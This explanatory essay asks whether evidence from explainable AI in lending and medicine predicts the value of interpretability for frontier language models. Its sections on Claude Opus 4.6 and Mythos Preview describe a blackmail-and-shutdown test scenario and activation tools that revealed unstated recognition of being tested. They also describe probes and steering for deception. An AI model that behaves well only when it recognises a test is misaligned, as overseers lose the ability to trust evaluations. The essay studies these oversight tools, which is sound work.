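# How far explainable AI in credit and medicine predicts the value of frontier model interpretability

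## What is being compared, and when does an explanation change a decision?

Explainable AI (XAI) methods give a person reasons for a model's output, usually after the model has been trained. Lenders use them to tell applicants why their credit score fell short, and hospitals use them to show a clinician which part of a scan drove a diagnosis. Neural network researchers now mostly use "interpretability" to mean the study of a network's internal computations, not just its inputs and outputs. Much of that work now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which today are mostly large language models. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that explainability deals with why a system produced an output, while interpretability deals with how the system works inside. They also note that the field has no universally accepted definitions,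 and they class the close study of network internals as a branch of XAI, so the distinction is partly a convention.

Explainable AI and frontier model interpretability both rest on the hope that people who understand a model better will make better decisions about it. Lending and medicine have used explanations for years, so researchers can check how they affected decisions. The record for frontier models is much shorter. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to put most of its effort into a long-term attempt to understand networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The record in lending and medicine may help forecast whether this work will succeed, but that depends on how alike the two practices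 are.

### A refused loan and a pre-release audit

When a lender in the United States turns down a credit applicant, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to notify her within 30 days of receiving her complete application, and either to give specific reasons or to tell her that she may ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, offers sample letters. In one of them, Form C-3 of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the lender explains that a scoring system gave points to each item of information and that the application did not earn enough. The letter then gives four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report. Short standard statements like these are called reason codes. The model behind them is a tabular model, which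 means its inputs are a fixed list of named variables.

Lenders have some freedom in choosing the four reasons. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts more than one method. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for bank references and 18 for occupation, and the refused applicant got 15 and 10. Bank references would come first, because she fell 25 points short there and 8 points short on occupation. Another accepted method compares her with all applicants. If their averages were 25 and 28, occupation would come first, because she fell 18 points short there and 10 points short on bank references. A lender using the same model could therefore honestly give the reasons for the same refusal in either order.

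The CFPB is stricter about accuracy. The lender must name factors that the system actually scored and may not omit a principal one, even if its link to creditworthiness seems unclear (the agency's example is "age of automobile"). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Congress intended the reasons to help the applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which states that consumers should benefit from knowing, for example, that a recent change of job was the reason for a denial.

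The other practice takes place inside an AI developer. Before Anthropic released its frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its auditors examined the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, which nobody can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of the tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in English, another tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt numbers close to the originals.

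One test put Opus 4.6 in a position to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down and who was having an affair. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model declined, gave ethical reasons, and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But a tool that translates the model's activations into English produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The tool's measure of test recognition passed five percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model's own words showed almost none. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably facing a test. Good conduct in a test that the model has recognised is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's training does not explicitly reward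 faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies with independent methods.

### What the methods do

Feature attribution methods divide one prediction among the input variables. The best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that case. The weights are the explanation. SHAP computes each variable's share with a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. A lender can use either method to rank the factors from which it draws its reason codes. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count LIME among the successes of XAI because it has helped people better judge which of two classifiers is superior. They also count counterfactual explanations as a success. These show a person which changes to the input, such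 as a lower debt, would have produced the outcome she wanted.

For images, the usual tool is the saliency map, a heat map that marks the regions said to have driven the output. A radiologist might see a red patch over part of one lung on a chest X-ray. The patch shows where the model's output came from but not why. Kästner and Crook illustrate the gap with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A highlight over the label would show that the label mattered. Researchers had to investigate the network itself to find neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to written words. That discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

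The simplest tool for such investigations is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect whether some property is present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of a network with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats. Those numbers define a direction, and the further a new activation lies along it, the more likely the text is about cats. A safety team can build probes for deception or evaluation awareness in the same way if it has examples to train them on.

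A single neuron seldom corresponds to a single concept. In another toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active components from a large set, which people can then try to label. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, *White-Box Interpretability* lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are hypotheses, and Astral Codex Ten recounts that a component researchers had taken to mean "God" turned out to fire on vaguely awe-inspiring passages and sometimes on unrelated text.

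Probes and SAEs only read a model's activations. In steering, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's tests and their results, covers both kinds of work on evaluation awareness. Researchers measured the model's unstated awareness that it was being tested, and they inhibited the internal representations of that awareness. If a model behaves worse once researchers have suppressed its recognition of the test, that recognition was at least partly responsible for its earlier good behaviour. Reading activations alone cannot establish this causal link.

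SAEs need a trained dictionary of components, and probes and steering usually need labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tried to avoid this preparation by using individual neurons of openly available models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually beat the neurons. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A team that already has good examples of a harm will therefore usually detect it better with an ordinary classifier. Looking inside the model is most promising when nobody has collected examples because nobody yet knows what the fault looks like.

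### Case decisions and system decisions

A case decision concerns one person or one output, such as whether to grant a loan or biopsy a patient. A system decision is about whether to train, change, release, restrict or withdraw the model itself. The refusal letter concerns a case decision, and the audit of Opus 4.6 concerns a system decision.

The distinction resembles the one XAI researchers draw between local explanations of a single prediction and global explanations of a whole model. But local explanations can also inform decisions about a whole system. For example, a bank might read ten thousand of its own reason codes, discover that occupation drives a third of its refusals, and rebuild the scoring model.

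System decisions are rarer and have more causes. Anthropic recently pushed back the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards and the model's alignment with human values. Interpretability results may have contributed to the worry about alignment, but an outsider cannot tell from a public statement like this.

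People disagree about how much decisions about an AI system should depend on understanding its internal workings. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that how a system works is a separate question from whether to authorise its use. Hospitals rely on examinations, monitoring of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence when they let surgeons operate, without requiring a theory of how surgeons think. By this argument, understanding the mechanism is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where no one monitors the system or can revoke its authority. They also argue that authorisation should apply to a particular use, since a model can do well at one task and fail at a similar one.

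Kästner and Crook argue that testing alone cannot establish that a complex model is safe, because the model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Safety also requires knowing how its parts work together, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in new situations. Much of the case for explanation depends on whether outside checks stay reliable. They largely do for loans, since the borrower repays or defaults, but less so for a model that can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues accept that evaluation awareness compromises behavioural evidence, but their remedy is a wider range of evaluators.

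### When a decision counts as changed

An explanation has changed a decision if the same people, with the same incentives and other evidence, would have decided differently without it. Small differences count, such as a lower limit on a loan, or a model released a month later or with an extra monitor.

By this test the refusal letter did not change the refusal, because the lender had already decided. The letter can still change later decisions. If the applicant sees a bankruptcy among the reasons, knows she never had one, disputes the credit report and gets the loan, the explanation changed a case decision. If she reads "insufficient credit experience", waits two years and applies again, it changed her decision about when to apply, but the lender judged a different application.

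Citing an explanation in a report also doesn't show that it changed a decision, only that someone thought it worth including. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools it experimented with during its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that their tool helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and revealed unstated evaluation awareness. Those claims are about what the auditors learned. Anthropic released the model, and as far as the claims show, it might have released the same model on the same terms without the tool. Perhaps the auditors already distrusted the blackmail test, and the readings made them more certain without changing anything they did. Counting citations can also miss explanations that did change a decision, because a finding that stopped a training run may never be published.

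Good evidence is easier to get for decisions on individual cases than for model releases. Researchers can show the same scans to two comparable groups of clinicians, one with heat maps and one without, and compare the diagnoses. A release happens only once, so the best evidence is a record of what the decision-makers intended before the finding arrived and what they did after it. Without that record, the best evidence is their own testimony, and they have an interest in saying they used their tools well.

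An explanation that confirms a sound decision has some value, but this strict test doesn't count it. The test also leaves out what people do because they expect to have to explain a decision. A lender that would have to write "age of automobile" in thousands of letters may drop the variable beforehand, and then the duty to explain has changed a system decision although no single explanation has. The test does count changes for the worse, such as when a heat map persuades a doctor to accept a wrong reading.

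### Five links

For an explanation to correct a mistake, five things have to hold:

1. Someone looks.
2. A fault exists.
3. The method shows it.
4. The result reaches someone with authority over the decision.
5. That person acts, and would not have acted otherwise.

In the false bankruptcy example, the lender gives reasons because the law requires them. The error is in the credit file, and the reason code names the bankruptcy, as the CFPB requires when that item triggers an automatic denial. The applicant disputes the file and reaches an employee who can reopen the case, and the employee reverses the refusal. If the lender would have refused her for low income anyway, every step before the reversal would still have happened, but she would not have got the loan.

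The five differences between the older practice and the newer one affect different links. One of them, legal compulsion, affects whether anyone looks. American lenders must state reasons to people they refuse, whereas Anthropic called its use of interpretability on Opus 4.6 an experiment. Mathur reports that Amodei wants legislation to make risk assessments and independent testing mandatory for frontier models.

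The kind of fault affects whether there is anything to find and whether a given method can show it. A lender or regulator looks for a fault it can describe in advance, such as a wrong entry or the use of a forbidden ground like race or sex. The auditors of Opus 4.6 had no list of variables to check and were looking for a difference between what the model wrote and what its activations encoded.

Scale and adversarial pressure also affect whether the method reveals the fault. Form C-1, the CFPB's checklist for refusals, has 23 named reasons and a line for "other". A modern language model has millions of neurons and trillions of connections, according to Astral Codex Ten. Adversarial pressure means that something works against detection. A frontier model may behave differently when an examiner is watching, unlike a credit score.

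Whether an explanation reaches the decision-maker and leads to action depends on who makes the decision. In credit, the applicant receives the explanation, but the lender decides on the loan. A developer's interpretability team can report more directly because it works for the company that decides on release, although that company also pays for any delay. Even people with the authority to decide can act on a finding only if they can repair the model, restrict its use or do without it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how often its outputs reflected them. That figure describes one model's outputs, not any hospital's decisions.

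## What have explanations changed in credit and medicine?

Medicine has better evidence on how explanations affect decisions about individual cases, because researchers have run controlled trials with clinicians. Lenders have issued reason codes for decades, but hardly anyone has tested their effects in such trials. For decisions about the systems themselves, the evidence in both fields comes from a few often-repeated examples.

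### Do heat maps mark the right place?

A heat map can help a radiologist catch a model's mistake only if it marks what drove the output. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven widely used saliency methods on chest X-rays, covering ten commonly diagnosed conditions such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Radiologists outlined each finding by hand, and the team measured how far each heat map overlapped with the outline and how often the map's hottest point fell inside it. Other radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. The heat maps consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM, which traces the model's output back to coarse regions of the image, did best of the seven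 but still fell well short of the radiologists, especially on small findings and ones with complicated shapes.

Results for mammograms are no better. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a study that checked whether the hottest point of the heat map lay within the lesion that experts had marked. It did 41 percent of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30 and 35 percent of the time for two related methods.

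A low score of this kind could mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is right and the model relied on something other than the disease. The same review separates plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, which is how well it fits what the model computed. Some models that detect a collapsed lung have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map for such a model would highlight the drain. Saporta's scoring would count that map as a miss, although it is the most useful one the radiologist could get. A map that highlighted the lung instead would score well and hide the fault.

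Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines therefore tests plausibility. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test of faithfulness that needs no radiologist. It replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. For example, a model with two inputs might output three times the first input minus the second. Its weights, 3 and −1, are a simple explanation of the model because they give the effect of a small change in each input. If they are replaced with random weights, say 0.5 and 2, the explanation must change too, because the model now does something else. A method that returns the same explanation before and after cannot be reporting what the model learned.

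Adebayo and colleagues did this to full image networks, scrambling all the weights at once, then layer by layer in a cascade, and separately one layer at a time with the others left alone. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had nothing true to learn about the categories, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a handwritten zero, most of the methods drew very similar maps for the two networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the model's weights and its training data. Their maps seem to have followed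 the edges and textures of the picture itself. In some cases, maps from the two networks looked alike but could be told apart by a numerical comparison, which a clinician would not have.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the check depends on the images. A handwritten zero is a bright shape on an empty background, so a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The paper tested pictures containing more than one object, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, and guided backpropagation passed the check. The paper also notes that nobody knows the correct map for a real image.

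Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it doesn't prove much either, since Grad-CAM passed and the hottest point on its heatmap still missed the lesion in most of the mammograms.

### Do clinicians use what the map shows?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an accurate map plainly shows that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

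Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0 percent, and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. They randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the problem and disregard the predictions.

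The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded), but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2, is compatible with heat maps slightly increasing the loss or reversing more than half of it, but not with reversing all of it.

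If the trial's point estimates held in practice, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good once about one case in five came from a biased model. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three. The estimates are too noisy to rely on, but a benefit that large would matter to a hospital, and a trial of this size could easily miss it.

The trial satisfies the strict test for a changed decision, since the two groups differed only in whether they saw heat maps. However, average accuracy would barely change if heat maps improved many diagnoses and worsened almost as many. Most of the loss with the biased model came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have. The participants answered a web survey and were younger than the average clinician, so behaviour on a ward could differ in either direction.

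Other studies of clinicians mostly find that the benefit comes from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was about seven readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had had the most practice by then.

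The same review rated only eight studies, 15.7 percent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias, and several of the eight measured opinions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability. Another randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation and found that they understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations best. Neither result shows that anyone made a better diagnosis. Trust may also be a poor measure of success, because clinicians in the Jabbour trial would have done better to trust the biased model less.

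One positive result shows how much the choice of cases matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement stated in its title, but also that participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always right, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy, including a persuasive explanation with no useful content.

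Researchers can test whether an explanation's content helps people or only persuades them by deliberately giving them wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested this with an insulin-dosing tool by shuffling the links between the patient's features and their contributions to the dose, then giving clinicians the scrambled reasons without telling them. If clinicians benefit as much from scrambled reasons as from real ones, the content of the reasons isn't helping. The test covered only ten cases, which is too few to settle the question.

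### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, a standardised difference in which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less emphasis on both.

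In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73 percent of the time, people were right 55 percent of the time, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. The participants decided when to follow the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at making that choice. An explanation improves accuracy only if it helps people tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. A list of important words in a hotel review may look equally sensible whether the advice is good or bad.

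The null result has limits. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that offered explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups also differed in other ways. They grouped different kinds of explanation together, and they suspect that an explanation's effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Many of the explanations may also have been poor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper critical of the field, cites a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most of these systems offered shallow explanations, and the most helpful kind, in which the user and the system adapt to each other, was also the least used. The pooled experiments are therefore better evidence about explanations as researchers usually build them than about the best that anyone could build.

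*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, points the other way. It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, this time only on generative AI, and found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

That is a real change from 2024, but several things weaken the finding. The comparison is with people alone, and a person can beat that baseline by deferring more to a stronger AI. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI on its own, and the paper reports no matching benefit of explanations over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The team tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests and calls the analysis exploratory. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, with small human audits. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains,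 which can mean that weak results went unpublished.

A language model can also write out reasons that contain facts the reader didn't know, and those facts may help even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The 2026 radiology review warns against treating such text as a view of the model's computation. A doctor can still learn something useful from the text, but that is a benefit of good advice and offers little support for the idea that seeing how a model works improves decisions. The follow-up also left out studies of simple predictive models, the kind most lenders use.

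### Credit

No published credit study appears to have compared people who saw explanations with a comparable group who did not, as the Jabbour trial did. Researchers have examined the quality of the explanations more closely.

In 2022 FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies technology in finance, published the most relevant test, which it carried out with researchers at Stanford. The team built credit models of varying complexity and ran open-source explanation tools and tools from seven companies on them. Some tools reliably found variables that mattered to an individual refusal, even in complex models, while others did poorly. No tool was best at everything, and the factors identified for the same refusal could vary with the tool and the model.

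Some disagreement between tools is harmless. Suppose an applicant has used 95 percent of her credit limit and has three cards at their maximum. These facts overlap so much that one tool may attribute a denial to the first and another to both, but she would learn roughly the same thing from either. Disagreement matters more when one tool lists her debts and another the length of her credit history, because she can pay down a debt this year but can only wait for a longer history. The CFPB's rules already let a lender choose among several methods for ranking reasons, and the newer tools widen that choice.

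The machine learning theorist Ulrike Luxburg sees this freedom as a serious weakness when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, summarised Luxburg's argument on a statistics blog after hearing her speak. A lender has little reason to reveal the real reasons for a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change that would get them approved. SHAP and LIME can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and either explanation can change if the model's training changes slightly. A lender could therefore pick an explanation that counts as accurate by some definition and still hides what matters. The argument includes no evidence of how often lenders do this, and FinRegLab's finding that some tools were reliable suggests that an examiner who tested a lender's tool could catch at least the crude cases.

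The evidence on whether explanations change applicants' outcomes is indirect. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers and sent some of them messages saying that they could view their credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments afterwards, and their scores rose slightly. Some people therefore change their behaviour when they learn how lenders see them, but the experiment only tested messages about a score. It does not show whether four reasons in a refusal letter would have the same effect.

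Evidence that reason codes led a lender to change its model is even harder to find. This may well have happened often, but lenders treat their scoring models as commercial secrets and would keep the reasons for a change in internal files. A trial could test how reason codes affect applicants fairly easily, by sending refused applicants letters with different amounts of detail and tracking their later applications, disputes and repayments, since lenders already hold most of the data.

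### Three faults in whole systems

The clearest case of an explanation changing a decision about a system comes from medicine, though the model was never used to treat patients. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable if-then rules, one of which lowered a patient's predicted risk of death if the patient had asthma.

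A rule-based model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care. Rich Caruana, who had trained a neural network on the same data, recounted the case with colleagues in 2015. The team decided against using the network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. They preferred a simpler model that was less accurate but that doctors could read.

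Here the explanation revealed a fault that ordinary testing could not easily have found. A test on past patients would have confirmed the rule, since past patients with asthma did survive more often. People caught the fault because they could read the model and knew enough medicine to object. But they read a rule model and drew a conclusion about a different model, the neural network. Most XAI methods compute explanations of a model's outputs after training, and nobody had done that for the network. The case therefore supports building readable models more strongly than it supports explaining opaque ones. The 2026 radiology review also finds a strong argument for the readable model when it performs comparably to an opaque one.

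Amazon's recruiting tool is the usual example outside medicine and credit. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained models on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, to rate new applicants. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

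It is less clear that an explanation exposed this fault, because anyone who compares the average ratings of men and women can see a skew without looking inside the model. Explanation probably made a difference by showing which words lowered a rating, which helps to locate the cause and patch it. Amazon also had other reasons to give up the project. According to Reuters, the models often recommended unqualified people, and executives had lost hope in the project. Amazon might well have abandoned the tool anyway, perhaps sooner, if the engineers had never identified the word "women's".

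Chest X-ray models have a similar history. According to the 2026 radiology review, models for pneumonia and COVID-19 learned to rely on signs that an image came from a portable machine or a particular hospital, because sicker patients were more likely to have such images. Breast cancer models trained on one manufacturer's scans did worse on another's. Researchers can discover such failures without explanations by testing a model at a second hospital, but explanations help them find out why. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used both methods on COVID-19 detectors. The detectors' accuracy fell at new hospitals, and the explanations showed that they had relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images. This is good evidence that explanation methods can reveal a real fault to specialists who look for one. But it is a research finding, and it leads to a system decision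 only if someone who runs such a model changes or withdraws it. Looking for such signals is harder when nobody has guessed what they are, and how to do it depends on the kind of fault.

### What the published record misses

The published record leaves out some of the successes. Suppose an engineer at a medical software company sees that a heat map keeps highlighting the hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, so she crops the images and retrains the model. The explanation led her to change the system, but probably nobody outside the company will hear about it. Much of the critical literature doesn't cover cases like hers either. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging, but they treat this as a secondary benefit and restrict their main argument to explanations meant to earn users' trust. They criticize the hope that explanations will make an opaque model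 trustworthy to its users, and the results from clinicians fit that criticism fairly well.

Failures also go unreported. A reader who had written a thesis on decision support for acute care commented on Hullman's post that they had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. The reader wrote that hospitals introduced such tools and staff stopped using them after a month or two. This is one anonymous comment and deserves little weight, but it describes a common way for a tool to fail without leaving a record, since a hospital has no reason to publish a paper about a feature its staff stopped using.

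Researchers also lack the totals needed to judge how often explanations help. The 2026 radiology review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning and appeared between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one formally measured the explanation's quality. So researchers know roughly how often their colleagues produced explanations, but almost nothing about how often those explanations were accurate or led anyone to change a model. Similarly, the asthma rule shows that reading a medical model can reveal a dangerous rule, but nobody has counted the models that people read without finding anything wrong. If one in ten readable models contained a dangerous rule, checking them would be clearly worthwhile. If one in ten thousand did, it might still be worthwhile, but a hospital would want to compare it with other uses of the same staff time.

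Few studies measure how explanations affect decisions about whole systems. The trials score a clinician's diagnosis of one patient, and hardly any ask a hospital committee whether to buy a model. Researchers could give several committees the same model with a hidden fault, show explanations to half of them, and count how many in each group approve it. Some researchers have tried something similar with software developers. When hospitals and lenders make such decisions, the evidence is still mostly anecdotes, and people retell the asthma story because its fault was surprising.

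## Do methods for small tabular models tell us anything about very large language models?

Every reason code refers to a variable that somebody chose, measured and named before any model existed, but the millions of neurons in a frontier language model were not chosen or named by anyone. An explanation method that works on thirty named inputs may therefore show nothing useful in such a network, and if so, the record from credit is a poor guide. This problem is more serious for some methods than for others.

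### Splitting a risk score between two variables

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the game-theory rule behind SHAP in 1953. In a credit model the players are the input variables, and the payoff they share is the prediction. If there are n variables, the share of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other variables. v(S) is the model's prediction from the variables in S alone, usually averaged over other people's values for the missing ones. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when variable i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the variables in which exactly the members of S come before i. A variable's share is therefore the average change it makes to the prediction when the variables are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

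Suppose a model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.10 before it has any information about her. Her card utilisation, the share of her credit limit she has used, raises the risk to 0.22 on its own. Her late payments alone raise it to 0.18, and the two together raise it to 0.40. If utilisation comes first, it adds 0.12, and late payments then add 0.18. If late payments come first, they add 0.08, and utilisation then adds 0.22. Averaging over the two orders gives utilisation a share of 0.17 and late payments a share of 0.13. The shares add up to 0.30, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40, as the formula guarantees.

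Even here the explanation leaves out how the two variables interact. Separately they add 0.12 and 0.08 to the predicted risk, so the other 0.10 of the rise comes from their combination, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between them. An applicant who sees 0.17 beside "card utilisation" might expect her risk to fall to 0.23 if she paid down her cards to a typical level, but the model's estimate would be roughly 0.18.

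Two variables have four subsets, and thirty have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Software samples the subsets or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. The extra subsets add computation but make the result no harder to read, because it is still thirty numbers beside thirty names. The applicant can understand "card utilisation" without knowing about the subsets, and an employee can check the figure against her file.

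### What a language model lacks

An engineer can also compute Shapley values for the words of a prompt. A 200-word prompt has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, so the values would be rough estimates. The bigger problem is that removing a word can change the meaning of the rest. Removing "not" from "she has not taken her tablets" makes the prompt false, whereas hiding a late payment from a credit model only withholds a fact. Like a heat map, the values also wouldn't show what the model did with the words.

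To find out what a language model did, researchers have to look at its activations. Unlike the columns in a bank's data, these have no data dictionary to explain them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, produces 3,584 numbers at each of its 28 layers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers can only guess what each number means from the texts that make it large, and the guess may be wrong. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern vanished with a different set of sentences.

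A credit model also answers only one question, so explaining enough of its refusals gives a fair account of the whole model. A language model answers any question in any format, and a small change of format can change its behaviour. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small open models judged the urgency of the same 60 patient cases, changing only whether the model had to pick one of four letters or could answer in its own words. Free text raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B by about 17 percentage points and lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. With 60 cases both figures are rough, but they are large enough to show that an explanation of how a model triages in one format may not apply in the other.

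Older tests show signs of the same difficulty. The best tools in FinRegLab's test coped even with complex credit models, whose inputs have names, while saliency maps did badly on chest X-rays, where no single pixel has a meaning. The two tests measured different things, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that having named inputs matters at least as much as model size.

### Manufacturing names with a sparse autoencoder

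Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to supply the missing names. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and its design is typical. If h is the list of 3,584 activations for one token, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

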